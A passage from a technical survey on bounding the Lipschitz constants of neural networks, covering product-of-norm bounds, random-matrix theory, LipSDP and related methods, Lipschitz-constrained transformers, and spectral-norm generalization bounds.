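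The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions. Than obtains a smaller upper bound by assuming that activations vary a lot, while Soleymani and colleagues construct networks in which some activations vary very little. In the two-neuron example, normalization multiplies the short column by 2.7 at every layer. With that factor in Than's formula, the upper bound also grows exponentially.

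The papers disagree about what normalization does to networks in general, and the ResNet18 figures are less convincing on this question than they look. Doubling the weights just before a batch normalization layer doubles the product of weight norms, but it also doubles $\sigma$, which halves the normalization factor and leaves the function unchanged. Part of the $10^{-25}$ may therefore only cancel weight growth that had no effect on the function. A network trained without normalization would have different weights, so deleting the normalization factors from the formula does not show how sensitive that network would be.

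The assumption of large variances is also strong. If a layer divides each neuron by its own $\sigma$, its Lipschitz constant is $1/\sigma$ for the neuron with the smallest $\sigma$, so a single neuron with a small $\sigma$ can undo the benefit. Layer normalization, which many language models use, computes $\sigma$ from each input's activations. A guarantee then needs $\sigma$ to be large on every input that can occur, including those that earlier errors have shifted. Without a lower bound on $\sigma$, only the small number added to the variance keeps the constant finite. If that number is $10^{-5}$, the constant can be as large as 316 per layer.

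### Products of random matrices

Random layers, unlike those in the constructions above, are not chosen to suit the layers before them. The simplest case is a product of $L$ square matrices of size $N \times N$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with variance $1/N$. When $N$ is large, each matrix has spectral norm close to 2, so the product of the norms is about $2^L$. But a unit vector chosen before the matrices are drawn keeps a length of about 1, because each matrix turns a vector of length 1 into $N$ independent numbers with variance $1/N$.

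The norm of the whole product lies between these two. *Generating random density matrices* (2010), a paper about random quantum states, gives the formula for large matrices:

$$\|G_L \cdots G_2 G_1\|_2^2 \approx \frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}.$$

*Bulk and soft-edge universality for singular values* (2014) gives the same upper edge for the squared singular values.

| Matrices $L$ | Product of the norms | Norm of the product |
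|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 7.5 |
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 11.7 |

For large $L$ the right-hand side of the formula is close to $e(L+1)$, so the norm grows like the square root of the number of matrices. *Products of Independent Gaussian Random Matrices* (2015) shows that the $L$th root of the norm tends to 1, so the norm grows more slowly than any exponential. No input gets the maximum stretch from every layer, as in the previous section's example of two unaligned matrices.

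Suppose a linear network has 24 such matrices and each layer adds an error of length 0.01. The recursion from the previous section, with $c = 2$, limits the final error to about 168,000. Replacing the products of norms with the norms of the actual products lowers the limit to about 1.3, which holds even if each error points in its worst direction. If the errors point in unrelated random directions, their combined length is again about 0.05.

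### Random ReLU networks

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyze because each input switches on a different set of neurons. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined how the true constant grows in the wide case, completing the result in a revision of October 2026. Their networks have $d$ inputs, $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons and one output. The hidden weights are Gaussian with variance $2/N$, which makes up for the half of each layer that ReLU switches off on average, and the output weights have variance 1. The biases, the constants that a layer adds before its ReLU, are all zero. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability

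$$c\,\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} ,$$

where $c$ and $C$ are fixed numbers.

Each square hidden matrix has a spectral norm of about $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. Going from one hidden layer to 20 adds 19 of these matrices, which multiplies the product bound by about $4 \times 10^8$, while $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ only doubles. The theorem leaves $c$ and $C$ unspecified, so it gives the growth rate but not the exact constant for a particular network.

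At any single input chosen in advance, the local sensitivity is of order $\sqrt d$ whatever the depth. The most sensitive input is worse by only a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln L}$. We can see where this factor comes from if we imagine checking the local sensitivity at a grid of inputs. Deeper networks change their active neurons over shorter distances, so the grid has to be finer, and the number of points grows roughly like $L^d$. The largest of $M$ comparable Gaussian values grows like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which is about $\sqrt{d \ln L}$ for a grid of this size.

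That reasoning gives only an upper bound, because the values at different grid points might be nearly identical. The revised paper proves that enough of them differ. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra suggested most of this part of the proof, and the researchers checked and rewrote it.

The main restriction is width. The upper bound requires

$$N \ge C\,d\,L^4 \ln^2(eL),$$

and the matching lower bound requires a width proportional to $dL^6\ln(eL)$. For 20 hidden layers and 1,000 inputs, even the weaker condition calls for at least 2.5 billion neurons per layer. Real networks are nowhere near that wide. The condition is what the proof needs, though, and narrower networks may well behave the same way.

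The theorem also concerns errors in the input, which has far fewer dimensions than a hidden layer. An unexplained term enters at a hidden layer, where it can point in any direction in $N$-dimensional space. Dirksen and colleagues show that the random layers stretch errors by at most a constant factor if the errors stay in a subspace fixed in advance, with dimension at most $N/L^2$. Without this restriction, errors could be stretched more. In the linear Gaussian case, the stretch over ten layers rises from about 1 to 5.3.

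### Biases and the earlier exponential bound

When the biases are random too, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as a Gaussian, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to

$$\sqrt d\,\big(\sqrt L + \sqrt{\ln N}\big),$$

while the lower bound stays at $\sqrt{d\ln(eL)}$. The true growth lies somewhere in between.

The $\sqrt L$ comes from a product bound in the proof. The biases can shift the activations by an amount that grows at most like $3^L$, so they matter mainly for inputs within a ball of roughly that radius. Covering the ball takes exponentially many grid points, but only the square root of the logarithm of their number enters the final bound.

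An earlier paper had used the product bound directly. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, proved that with high probability

$$\frac14\sqrt d \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\le\; C\,(3\sqrt2)^L\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\;\sqrt d ,$$

where the lower bound requires symmetric biases and a width of at least a constant times $dL^2$. At 20 layers, the factor $(3\sqrt2)^L$ is about $3.6 \times 10^{12}$. Buchanan and colleagues had already avoided this exponential factor in 2021 for extremely wide networks without biases. The newer result shows that in wide networks with the usual kinds of random biases, almost all of the gap was slack in the upper bound. The older bound still has a use, because it requires only $N > d + 2$ and therefore covers much narrower networks.

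None of these random networks contains normalization, and adding it can change the results. Soleymani and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues showing that gradients can grow exponentially with depth in infinitely wide, batch-normalized networks with random weights. Meterez and colleagues later avoided this growth for linear layers, provided that the input batch is far enough from rank-deficient.

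### What training can change

Random layers avoid exponential growth because the directions they stretch most are unrelated from one layer to the next. Training adjusts all the layers together, so it could align these directions, and a short calculation shows that it does in one simple case.

Take a network that computes $W_2W_1x$, with no nonlinearity, and train it by gradient descent with extremely small steps. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $W_2W_1$. By the chain rule, the weights change at the rates

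$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = -W_2^\top G, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = -G\,W_1^\top .$$

From these it follows that $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ both change at the rate

$$-\big(W_2^\top G\,W_1^\top + W_1G^\top W_2\big),$$

so the difference between them stays constant throughout training. If the weights start close to zero and then grow, this difference becomes negligible compared with the weights, and

$$W_2^\top W_2 \approx W_1W_1^\top .$$

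The two layers then have nearly the same spectral norm, and the first sends the vector it stretches most into the direction that the second stretches most. Therefore $\|W_2W_1\|_2 \approx \|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2$, and the product bound is almost exact. The same holds for every pair of neighboring layers in a deeper linear network, so its Lipschitz constant is close to the product of its layer norms.

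Ordinary training differs from this setting because standard random weights do not start close to zero, as the spectral norm of 2.83 above shows. The calculation for the full matrices also fails with ReLUs, because different inputs activate different neurons. In the 10-layer ReLU network and the ResNet18 that Than trained, the spectral norms often rose well above 1 and the activations in several layers became much more variable. Larger weights could cause both changes without any alignment.

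Training can also make a network more sensitive in other ways. Geuchen and colleagues cite proofs that, in networks with one hidden layer, gradient training tends to find solutions that are vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen perturbations. For deep ReLU networks, Dirksen and colleagues leave bounds after training to future work. They cite one extension to trained networks, by Evangelidis and Krahmer, which covers smooth activation functions and "lazy" training, where the weights barely move from their random starting values. Even in that setting, the upper bound at initialization grows exponentially with depth.

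## Measured sensitivity of trained networks compared with the product bound

Random-weight theory explains little about networks after ordinary training, but researchers can measure those networks directly. They cannot test every possible input, so they cannot measure the Lipschitz constant itself, only bound it from above and below. The product bound is an upper bound. The largest local sensitivity in a sample of inputs is a lower bound, because the local sensitivity at any input is at most the Lipschitz constant.

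### Two bounds around the true constant

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked the product bound and the measured local sensitivity of networks during training. Their largest example was ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier with residual connections, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Its product bound was about $10^{27}$ before training. During training, the gap between the bound and the largest local sensitivity among 200,000 images reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

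The trends the researchers fitted to the last 30 of 90 passes through the data imply that the product bound grew roughly 20-fold, while the largest measured sensitivity rose by about a fifth.

The product bound is forty orders of magnitude above the lower bound, but it may overestimate the true constant by less than that, because the true constant could be anywhere between the two. The product bound covers every possible array of pixel values, including static that looks like no photograph, while the lower bound covers only the sample.

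Khromov and Singh tested a network small enough for a dense search of its input region. It had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on 45 points to sort points in a plane into three classes. The largest local sensitivity was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 across a million points spread over the whole region. The product bound was 389.1. The maximum at the training points was thus within 6% of the maximum from the dense search, while the product bound was 2.7 times that maximum.

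The training points worked well here because the network is most sensitive near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries. The same may be true of image classifiers, but nobody can check this by dense sampling. An ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, and trying only two settings for each would take about $10^{45{,}313}$ measurements.

### Some of the growth is real

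In Khromov and Singh's experiments, training increased both the sensitivity of the networks and the product bound. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained on MNIST1D, a small benchmark with 40 numbers per input. With 256 hidden neurons, the largest measured sensitivity grew 63-fold during training and the product bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the measured sensitivity grew 40-fold and the bound only 10-fold.

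Training also changed the effect of depth. The team compared networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons. With random weights, the largest measured sensitivity fell as depth increased beyond two hidden layers. After training, it grew roughly as the square of the depth, while the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3. Five small networks are too few to distinguish a power law from a slow exponential, so these results are weak evidence about networks with 50 layers. They do show that depth can increase sensitivity in trained networks even when it reduces sensitivity in networks with random weights.

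Bounds on single operations can also be nearly exact on real data. The softmax function turns attention scores into averaging weights, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. In the paper's experiments, which perturbed the attention scores that two language models produced on ordinary prompts, the largest ratio of output change to input change was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3. A product bound, however, assumes that every step of the network reaches its worst case at once.

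### Why a sampled maximum is not a guarantee

Khromov and Singh looked for inputs with higher local sensitivity than the ones they had sampled. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they measured the network's local sensitivity at every image in the ImageNet training set and picked the 1,000 images with the highest values. They averaged these images in pairs and measured the sensitivity at the resulting million blends. The distribution of sensitivities shifted upward, but by less than a factor of two.

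They also tried adversarial images, which are altered slightly to raise the network's error. The largest sensitivity rose by less than 5% in three of six small classifiers and fell in the other three. Adding random noise to the inputs of other small networks also made little difference.

These results make it unlikely that the network's sensitivity is near $10^{27}$ at any input resembling a normal photograph. They are weaker evidence about the true Lipschitz constant, because none of the searches directly maximized local sensitivity. An attack that raises the error searches for inputs the network gets wrong, which need not be the inputs where it is most sensitive.

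The sampled maximum also kept rising as the sample grew:

| Images sampled | Average largest sensitivity, ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 221 |
| 100,000 | 235 |
| 200,000 | 249 |
| 400,000 | 262 |

Khromov and Singh's reported percentages imply a maximum of about 279 for the full training set. The growth is slow, but we can't tell from these numbers where it would stop.

Rare inputs are a bigger problem than slow growth. Suppose the network is thousands of times more sensitive at one input in a million. A random sample of 200,000 inputs has an 82% chance of missing all of these, and the largest measured sensitivity then gives no sign that anything was missed. The batch-normalized networks of Soleymani and colleagues are an extreme case, since random noise revealed almost no sign of their exponential growth.

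Khromov and Singh measured how the output responds to a change in the image. Even a perfect sample of inputs would not be enough to determine how the output responds to an unexplained term, because the term changes an activation in the middle of the network and can give it a value that no image would produce.

### Why exact computation is out of reach

A guarantee therefore requires an upper bound, and the tightest is the exact Lipschitz constant. In a ReLU network, each input activates some set of neurons, and as long as that set stays the same, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among all the matrices that can occur.

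A network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. With 300 neurons, that can be more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe, and it is not obvious which of them some input can produce.

There is probably no algorithm that can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of every network in polynomial time. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, cite a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman that the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm. This does not make every network hard, but the existing exact methods take exponential time, as Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*.

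### How LipSDP improves on the product bound

Various methods compromise between the exact constant and the product bound. The best known is LipSDP, mentioned earlier, which uses one more fact about each neuron.

Take two inputs. Let $t_i$ be the difference in what neuron $i$ receives and $s_i$ the difference in what it puts out. The product bound only uses the fact that a ReLU never increases a difference, so $|s_i| \le |t_i|$. But a ReLU also never reverses one. If its input goes up, its output goes up or stays the same. Both facts together say that

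$$s_i\,(t_i - s_i) \ge 0 .$$

Write $\Delta x$ for the difference between the inputs and $\Delta f$ for the difference between the outputs. LipSDP looks for a number $K$ and nonnegative multipliers $\lambda_i$ such that

$$K^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta f\|^2 - 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, s_i\,(t_i - s_i) \;\ge\; 0$$

for every choice of $\Delta x$ and the $s_i$, whether or not a real ReLU could produce it. In the real network the sum is never negative, so the inequality implies $\|\Delta f\| \le K\|\Delta x\|$.

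The earlier example $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$, with its product bound of 2, shows the method at work. If the input changes by $d$, then $t_1 = d$, $t_2 = -d$ and $\Delta f = s_1 + s_2$. With $K = 1$ and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side becomes

$$d^2 - (s_1+s_2)^2 - 2s_1(d - s_1) - 2s_2(-d - s_2) = (d - s_1 + s_2)^2 .$$

A square is never negative, so $K = 1$ is a valid bound, and it is exact.

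Finding the best multipliers means solving a semidefinite program, an optimization problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Syed and Hu show that the product bound corresponds to one choice of multipliers, so the best multipliers never give a worse bound, though it can still be too high. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that the inequality is sufficient for a Lipschitz bound but not necessary.

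Researchers found counterexamples to the guarantee of a version of LipSDP that used a full matrix of multipliers to combine different neurons. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by giving each neuron its own multiplier, as above.

### The Combettes–Pesquet bound

A bound that Combettes and Pesquet published in 2020 also exploits the limits on a ReLU's slope, but without an optimization problem. For ReLU networks, it comes from writing

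$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12 |z| .$$

The first half is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before taking the norm. Only the second half needs the usual product. For two weight matrices this gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \le \tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\|_2 + \tfrac12\,\|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2 .$$

In the $|x|$ network $W_2W_1 = 0$, so the bound is 1, which is again exact.

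With more layers, the same split happens at every ReLU. The resulting bound is an average over all the ways to cut the chain of matrices into runs, with each way contributing the product of the norms of its runs. For the 20-layer network from an earlier section, whose odd and even layers undo each other, the true Lipschitz constant is 1 and the product bound is 1,048,576. The Combettes–Pesquet formula gives about 699. This bound still grows exponentially with depth, but by about 37% per layer instead of 100%.

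### How much the tighter bounds gain

Tighter methods improve modestly on the product bound for small trained networks. Kuang and colleagues tested a three-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, trained to read handwritten digits. Its product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, a version of LipSDP that works through the layers in order, gave a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes.

About half of that improvement comes from rescaling the weights, which is much simpler than semidefinite programming. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 1,000, then dividing all its outgoing weights by 1,000, leaves the network's function unchanged but can change the product bound a lot. Kuang and colleagues prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product bound. They also searched for the rescaling that made the bound smallest, and got 21.94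 in 31 seconds.

The size of a product bound can mislead, because part of it may only reflect how a network divides its weights between layers. Kuang and colleagues say that the gap between the rescaled product bound and the bounds from semidefinite methods almost disappears when the network is trained with an adaptive optimizer.

The product bound is looser in deeper networks, so LipSDP can improve on it more. Kuang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the product bound was too high by factors from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. But LipSDP takes a lot of computation on deeper networks because its matrix has a row for every input, neuron and output. A network with 24 layers of 1,000 neurons needs a matrix with more than 576 million entries, though most of them are zero.

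Recent work has mostly tried to reduce this computation. The layer-by-layer approach replaces the large matrix with a series of small ones, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the problem into an eigenvalue problem and keeps the same optimal bound. Syed and Hu's formulas avoid semidefinite programs. On random networks with 100 layers of 100 neurons, their best formula gave 67.6, compared with 74.6 for the earlier ECLipsE-Fast.

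The largest networks in that comparison had 100 layers of 160 neurons, or about 2.5 million weights. Xu and Sivaranjani let each neuron have its own range of slopes, which in principle covers activation functions such as GELU, but their method does not handle attention.

### What the tighter bounds still miss

Faster solvers would not remove all the slack. Take the network

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-1000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)\big),$$

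which Kuang and colleagues use as an example. The inner ReLU never gives a negative number, so the outer one always gives zero. The true Lipschitz constant is 0, and the product bound is a million. LipSDP can't improve on it. Its bound has to hold for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, including the function that returns its input unchanged. With that function the network would compute $-1{,}000{,}000\,x$.

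Biases cause a similar problem. Suppose a hidden layer has 100 neurons, and the network adds the outputs of half of them and subtracts the rest:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \dots - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-99).$$

As $x$ increases, the slope alternates between 1 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. If only the biases change, so that all 50 positive terms switch on at $x = 0$ and all 50 negative ones at $x = 1$, the slope between 0 and 1 is 50. LipSDP does not use the biases, so its bound is the same for both networks and must be at least 50. Kuang and colleagues prove that slack of this kind can grow in proportion to the width of each layer. The slack multiplies across layers, so semidefinite bounds can also be exponentially loose.

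One way around this is to bound the network's sensitivity only within a small region of inputs. Many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout such a region, which fixes their slopes at 1 or 0. The local method of Xu and Sivaranjani computes the slope ranges layer by layer and uses them to tighten the bound. When the region is small enough, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the region's center and still holds throughout the region.

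An unexplained term of known size needs a guarantee only for activations within a certain distance, so a local bound suits it better. The method can also cover only some consecutive layers, so it could start where the error enters. But the region must contain every activation the errors could produce, and a guarantee for all inputs would need enough regions to cover all of them. Kuang and colleagues add that local methods that work by limiting the range of each neuron become uninformative when the region is large. Errors from earlier layers could easily make it large.

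### Training a transformer to have a small constant

The other approach is to train a network so that its product bound is small. The 145-million-parameter transformers of Newhouse and colleagues, introduced earlier, are a useful test of what is lost by doing this. The full results include a middle setting and the amount of internet text used for training.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation entry |
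|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (standard baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model that matches the baseline also needed four times as much training text. The curve has only a few points, and better training methods might improve it. Still, the models regained almost all of the accuracy only at bounds that were already far too large to use.

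Changing the architecture alone did not help. LipsFormer, a 2023 design, replaces the parts of a transformer that have no finite Lipschitz constant but does not limit the weights during training. In the team's reimplementation, it had a Lipschitz bound of $10^{130}$ and predicted 30.1% of tokens correctly.

### How the transformer bound reaches $10^{264}$

Newhouse and colleagues compute their bound in two passes. They define the size of an activation as the root mean square of a token's entries, taking the largest value over all tokens. The first pass limits how large activations can get. The initial word vectors have size at most 1. A feedforward block can multiply the size by at most the product of its two matrices' norms, and the team divides GELU by 1.1289 so that its slope never exceeds 1. Attention averages vectors over tokens, and an average can't be larger than the largest vector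 in it, so only the norms of the attention matrices affect the bound.

The second pass follows the Lipschitz constant. If it is $M$ before a residual block and the block itself has constant $M_{\text{block}}$, then afterwards it is at most

$$\frac{23}{24}\,M + \frac{1}{24}\,M\,M_{\text{block}},$$

because the network has 24 residual connections and gives each block a weight of 1/24.

Attention is where the passes meet. For each token it computes three vectors: a query $q$ and a key $k$, which set the scores, and a value $v$, which goes into the average. After a change to how the scores are scaled, the constant of this step is at most

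$$\max\big(1,\; \|v\|\max(\|q\|, \|k\|)\big),$$

where each norm stands for the largest size that the first pass allows. If every weight norm is 1, all of these sizes are at most 1, and every block has a constant of about 1. Depth then adds almost nothing. Most of the bound of 10 comes from a final step that multiplies the output scores by 8.

With larger weight norms, the activation limit grows exponentially with depth, and the attention formula then squares it. The exponent of the final bound therefore grows roughly with the square of the depth. Setting every norm to 16 in these formulas gives about $10^{275}$, which on this scale is reasonably close to the reported figure. The activation limit reaches about $10^{18}$ before the last attention block, while the largest entry the team saw was 160.

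In this calculation, the activation limits account for about 220 of the 275 orders of magnitude. The team's networks have no normalization layers to keep activations small. Even if someone proved that no activation exceeds 160, the same formulas would give more than $10^{100}$.

### How much the small bound guarantees

Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it looks, because it limits the root mean square of the output change, not the change in any single score. A language model outputs one score per token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a root-mean-square change of 0.1 allows one score to change by about 22 if the others stay the same, which is easily enough to change the prediction.

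The team's fast method for limiting norms is approximate, and the norms ended up about 10% above their targets, so a certificate has to use the actual norms. The paper also divides the Lipschitz constant of each feedforward block by 1.1289, although the rescaled GELU already has a constant of 1. Correcting this would raise the bound of 10 by only about 6%.

Small networks do much better. Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 to predict the works of Shakespeare one character at a time. It reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a deeper and wider published baseline, although the team cautions that the baseline may not be well tuned. Predicting the next character of Shakespeare is much easier than predicting internet text, so this result doesn't show that networks in general can keep a small Lipschitz bound without performing much worse.

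The team also trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a product bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. When the team altered images to fool the classifiers, the one with the smaller bound kept its accuracy under larger changes. Reducing a product bound during training can therefore make a network less sensitive in practice, although the two classifiers were also trained with different optimizers, which may explain part of the difference.

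Kuang and colleagues go further and choose an activation function that makes the product bound tighter. The function replaces each number $z$ with the pair $(\cos z, \sin z)$, which moves around a circle at a constant rate as $z$ changes. The layer therefore never switches off as a ReLU does, and its local sensitivity is the same everywhere. The function also removes the need for separate biases, which caused the slack in the earlier example.

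With this function and the plain product bound, their classifiers had a lower loss than four more elaborate methods at most of the Lipschitz limits they tested. Their autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images without increasing the distance between any two of them in a learned norm, had 12–24% less error than principal component analysis, a standard linear method. These comparisons are only with other constrained or linear methods, so they do not show how much the constraint reduces accuracy relative to ordinary training.

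## Generalization bounds built on products of spectral norms

Theorists also use the product of spectral norms to bound a trained network's error on new data. In their proofs, they change the weights slightly and limit how far the output can move, a step shared with any bound on an unexplained term. Since 2017, researchers have computed these bounds for many trained networks, compared them with measured errors and looked for ways to remove the product.

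### Guarantees about new data

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a network's error rate on new examples from the same source as its training data. The simplest way to get one is to hold some examples back from training. If a network misclassifies 2% of 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 3.4% on its true error rate, with 95% confidence.

The same calculation is invalid for the training examples, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows, because training selected the network for doing well on them. A network could memorize them all and fail on everything else. The usual remedy is a guarantee that covers every network training might have selected. Suppose researchers fix a list of $N$ candidate networks before they see the $m$ training examples. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network on the list satisfies

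$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Choosing a network after seeing the data adds a term to the bound that grows with $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of networks training could choose from. $\ln N$ is proportional to the number of bits needed to specify the chosen network. With 60,000 examples and a list of 1,024 networks, the extra term is under one percentage point. A network with five million weights takes 160 million bits to specify at 32 bits per weight, which raises the extra term to about 3,000 percentage points.

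A bound may not need such a precise description of the weights. An example's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the margin is 10, a change in the weights that moves every score by less than 5 can't alter the classification. A bound can therefore use a coarser description of the weights, provided that it counts every training example with a margin of $\gamma$ or less as an error. The more the layers amplify an error in the weights, the more precise the description must be.

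### Two bounds and the product inside them

Take a network with $L$ weight matrices $W_i$ and ReLUs between them, inputs of length at most $B$, and layers of at most $h$ neurons. Let $E$ be its error rate on new data and $\hat E_\gamma$ the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

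$$E \le \hat E_\gamma + \tilde O\left(\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt m}\,\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\left(\sum_{i=1}^L\left(\frac{\|W_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the width. The matrices $M_i$ are reference points chosen before training, such as zero or the identity. The $(2,1)$ norm sums the lengths of the rows of $W_i - M_i$, one per neuron. For activation functions other than ReLU, the product would also include their Lipschitz constants as factors.

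The bound of Neyshabur and colleagues uses Frobenius norms instead:

$$E \le \hat E_\gamma + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2^2\,\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2} + \ln\frac{Lm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2\,m}}\right).$$

The ratio $\|W_i\|_F^2/\|W_i\|_2^2$ is the stable rank, roughly the number of directions that the matrix stretches by a comparable amount. It is 1 if the matrix has only one nonzero singular value and $h$ if all $h$ singular values are equal.

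Both proofs track errors through the layers. Bartlett and colleagues replace each weight matrix with the nearest matrix in a finite set and bound the resulting error with the recursion from an earlier section. Neyshabur and colleagues add random noise to the weights and apply the perturbation lemma from the same section. Their proof gives explicit constants, so we can work through it numerically.

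Rescale the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm $\beta$, which leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. With probability at least one half, no layer's noise matrix has a spectral norm above $\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$. By the lemma, the output then moves by less than $\gamma/4$ if

$$\sigma = \frac{\gamma}{42\,L\,B\,\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4Lh)}} .$$

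A network that tolerates a lot of noise needs only a rough description. PAC-Bayes theory makes this precise by charging for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the noisy trained weights and a distribution fixed before training. If that distribution is Gaussian noise around zero with the same $\sigma$, the charge is the sum of the squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$, and

$$E \le \hat E_\gamma + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL} + \ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}} .$$

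The product of norms makes $\sigma$ small, and a small $\sigma$ makes the charge large.

### A bound of 27 million percent

Suppose a network has five 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrices, each with spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm 31.6, like the random Gaussian matrices discussed earlier. Suppose also that the inputs have length at most 10 and that all 60,000 training examples have margins above 10. A typical weight is then about 0.03 in size, but the proof allows noise of only 0.000003. The KL term is about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, and the upper bound on the error rate on new data is 273,000, or 27 million percent. Bringing the bound below 100% would require about 4.5 quadrillion training examples.

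The product of spectral norms contributes a factor of only $2^5 = 32$ to this limit. If every spectral norm were halved, the product would be 1 and the limit would still be about 850,000%. The rest comes from the terms for the five million weights and the width, and from the constants in the proof. With 24 such layers, the product contributes a factor of 17 million and everything else about 97,000. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) attributes the vacuousness of norm-based bounds to exponential growth with depth. That fits the 24-layer network, but the five-layer network shows that a bound can be vacuous even when other factors contribute most of its size.

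Without constants and logarithms, both spectral bounds come to about 730 for the five-layer network. The classical parameter-counting bound, simplified in the same way, is $Lh/\sqrt m$, or about 20. It is vacuous too, but smaller because weight norms enter it only through logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues note that even if the product of norms times $B$ is no larger than the margin, their bound is smaller than the parameter-counting bound only when each Frobenius norm is well below $\sqrt{h/L}$ times the spectral norm.

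### How the bounds did in tests

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, tested a norm-based bound on a network with two layers of weights and 600 hidden neurons, trained to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The bound used the path norm, which multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds the results. It became vacuous during the first pass through the training data, even though they had started with weights 400 times smaller than usual to keep the bound small. Penalizing the path norm kept the bound on error below 100% only when the penalty was so strong that the network misclassified about 20–30% of its training examples. The network had only two layers of weights, so exponential growth with depth can't explain this failure.

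A bound with very large constants might still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues found encouraging evidence of this in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. The product of its spectral norms rose and fell with the gap between test and training error, and was higher when they trained the network on random labels. The product kept growing after the gap leveled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

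Larger experiments gave the opposite result. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 measures. Their main analysis covers 2,187 networks that differ in seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate. They scored each measure with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and −1 if it reverses every pair. The spectral bound scored −0.537 overall and −0.908 when only the depth varied. Deeper networks in this study had larger spectral bounds but smaller gaps between training and test error.

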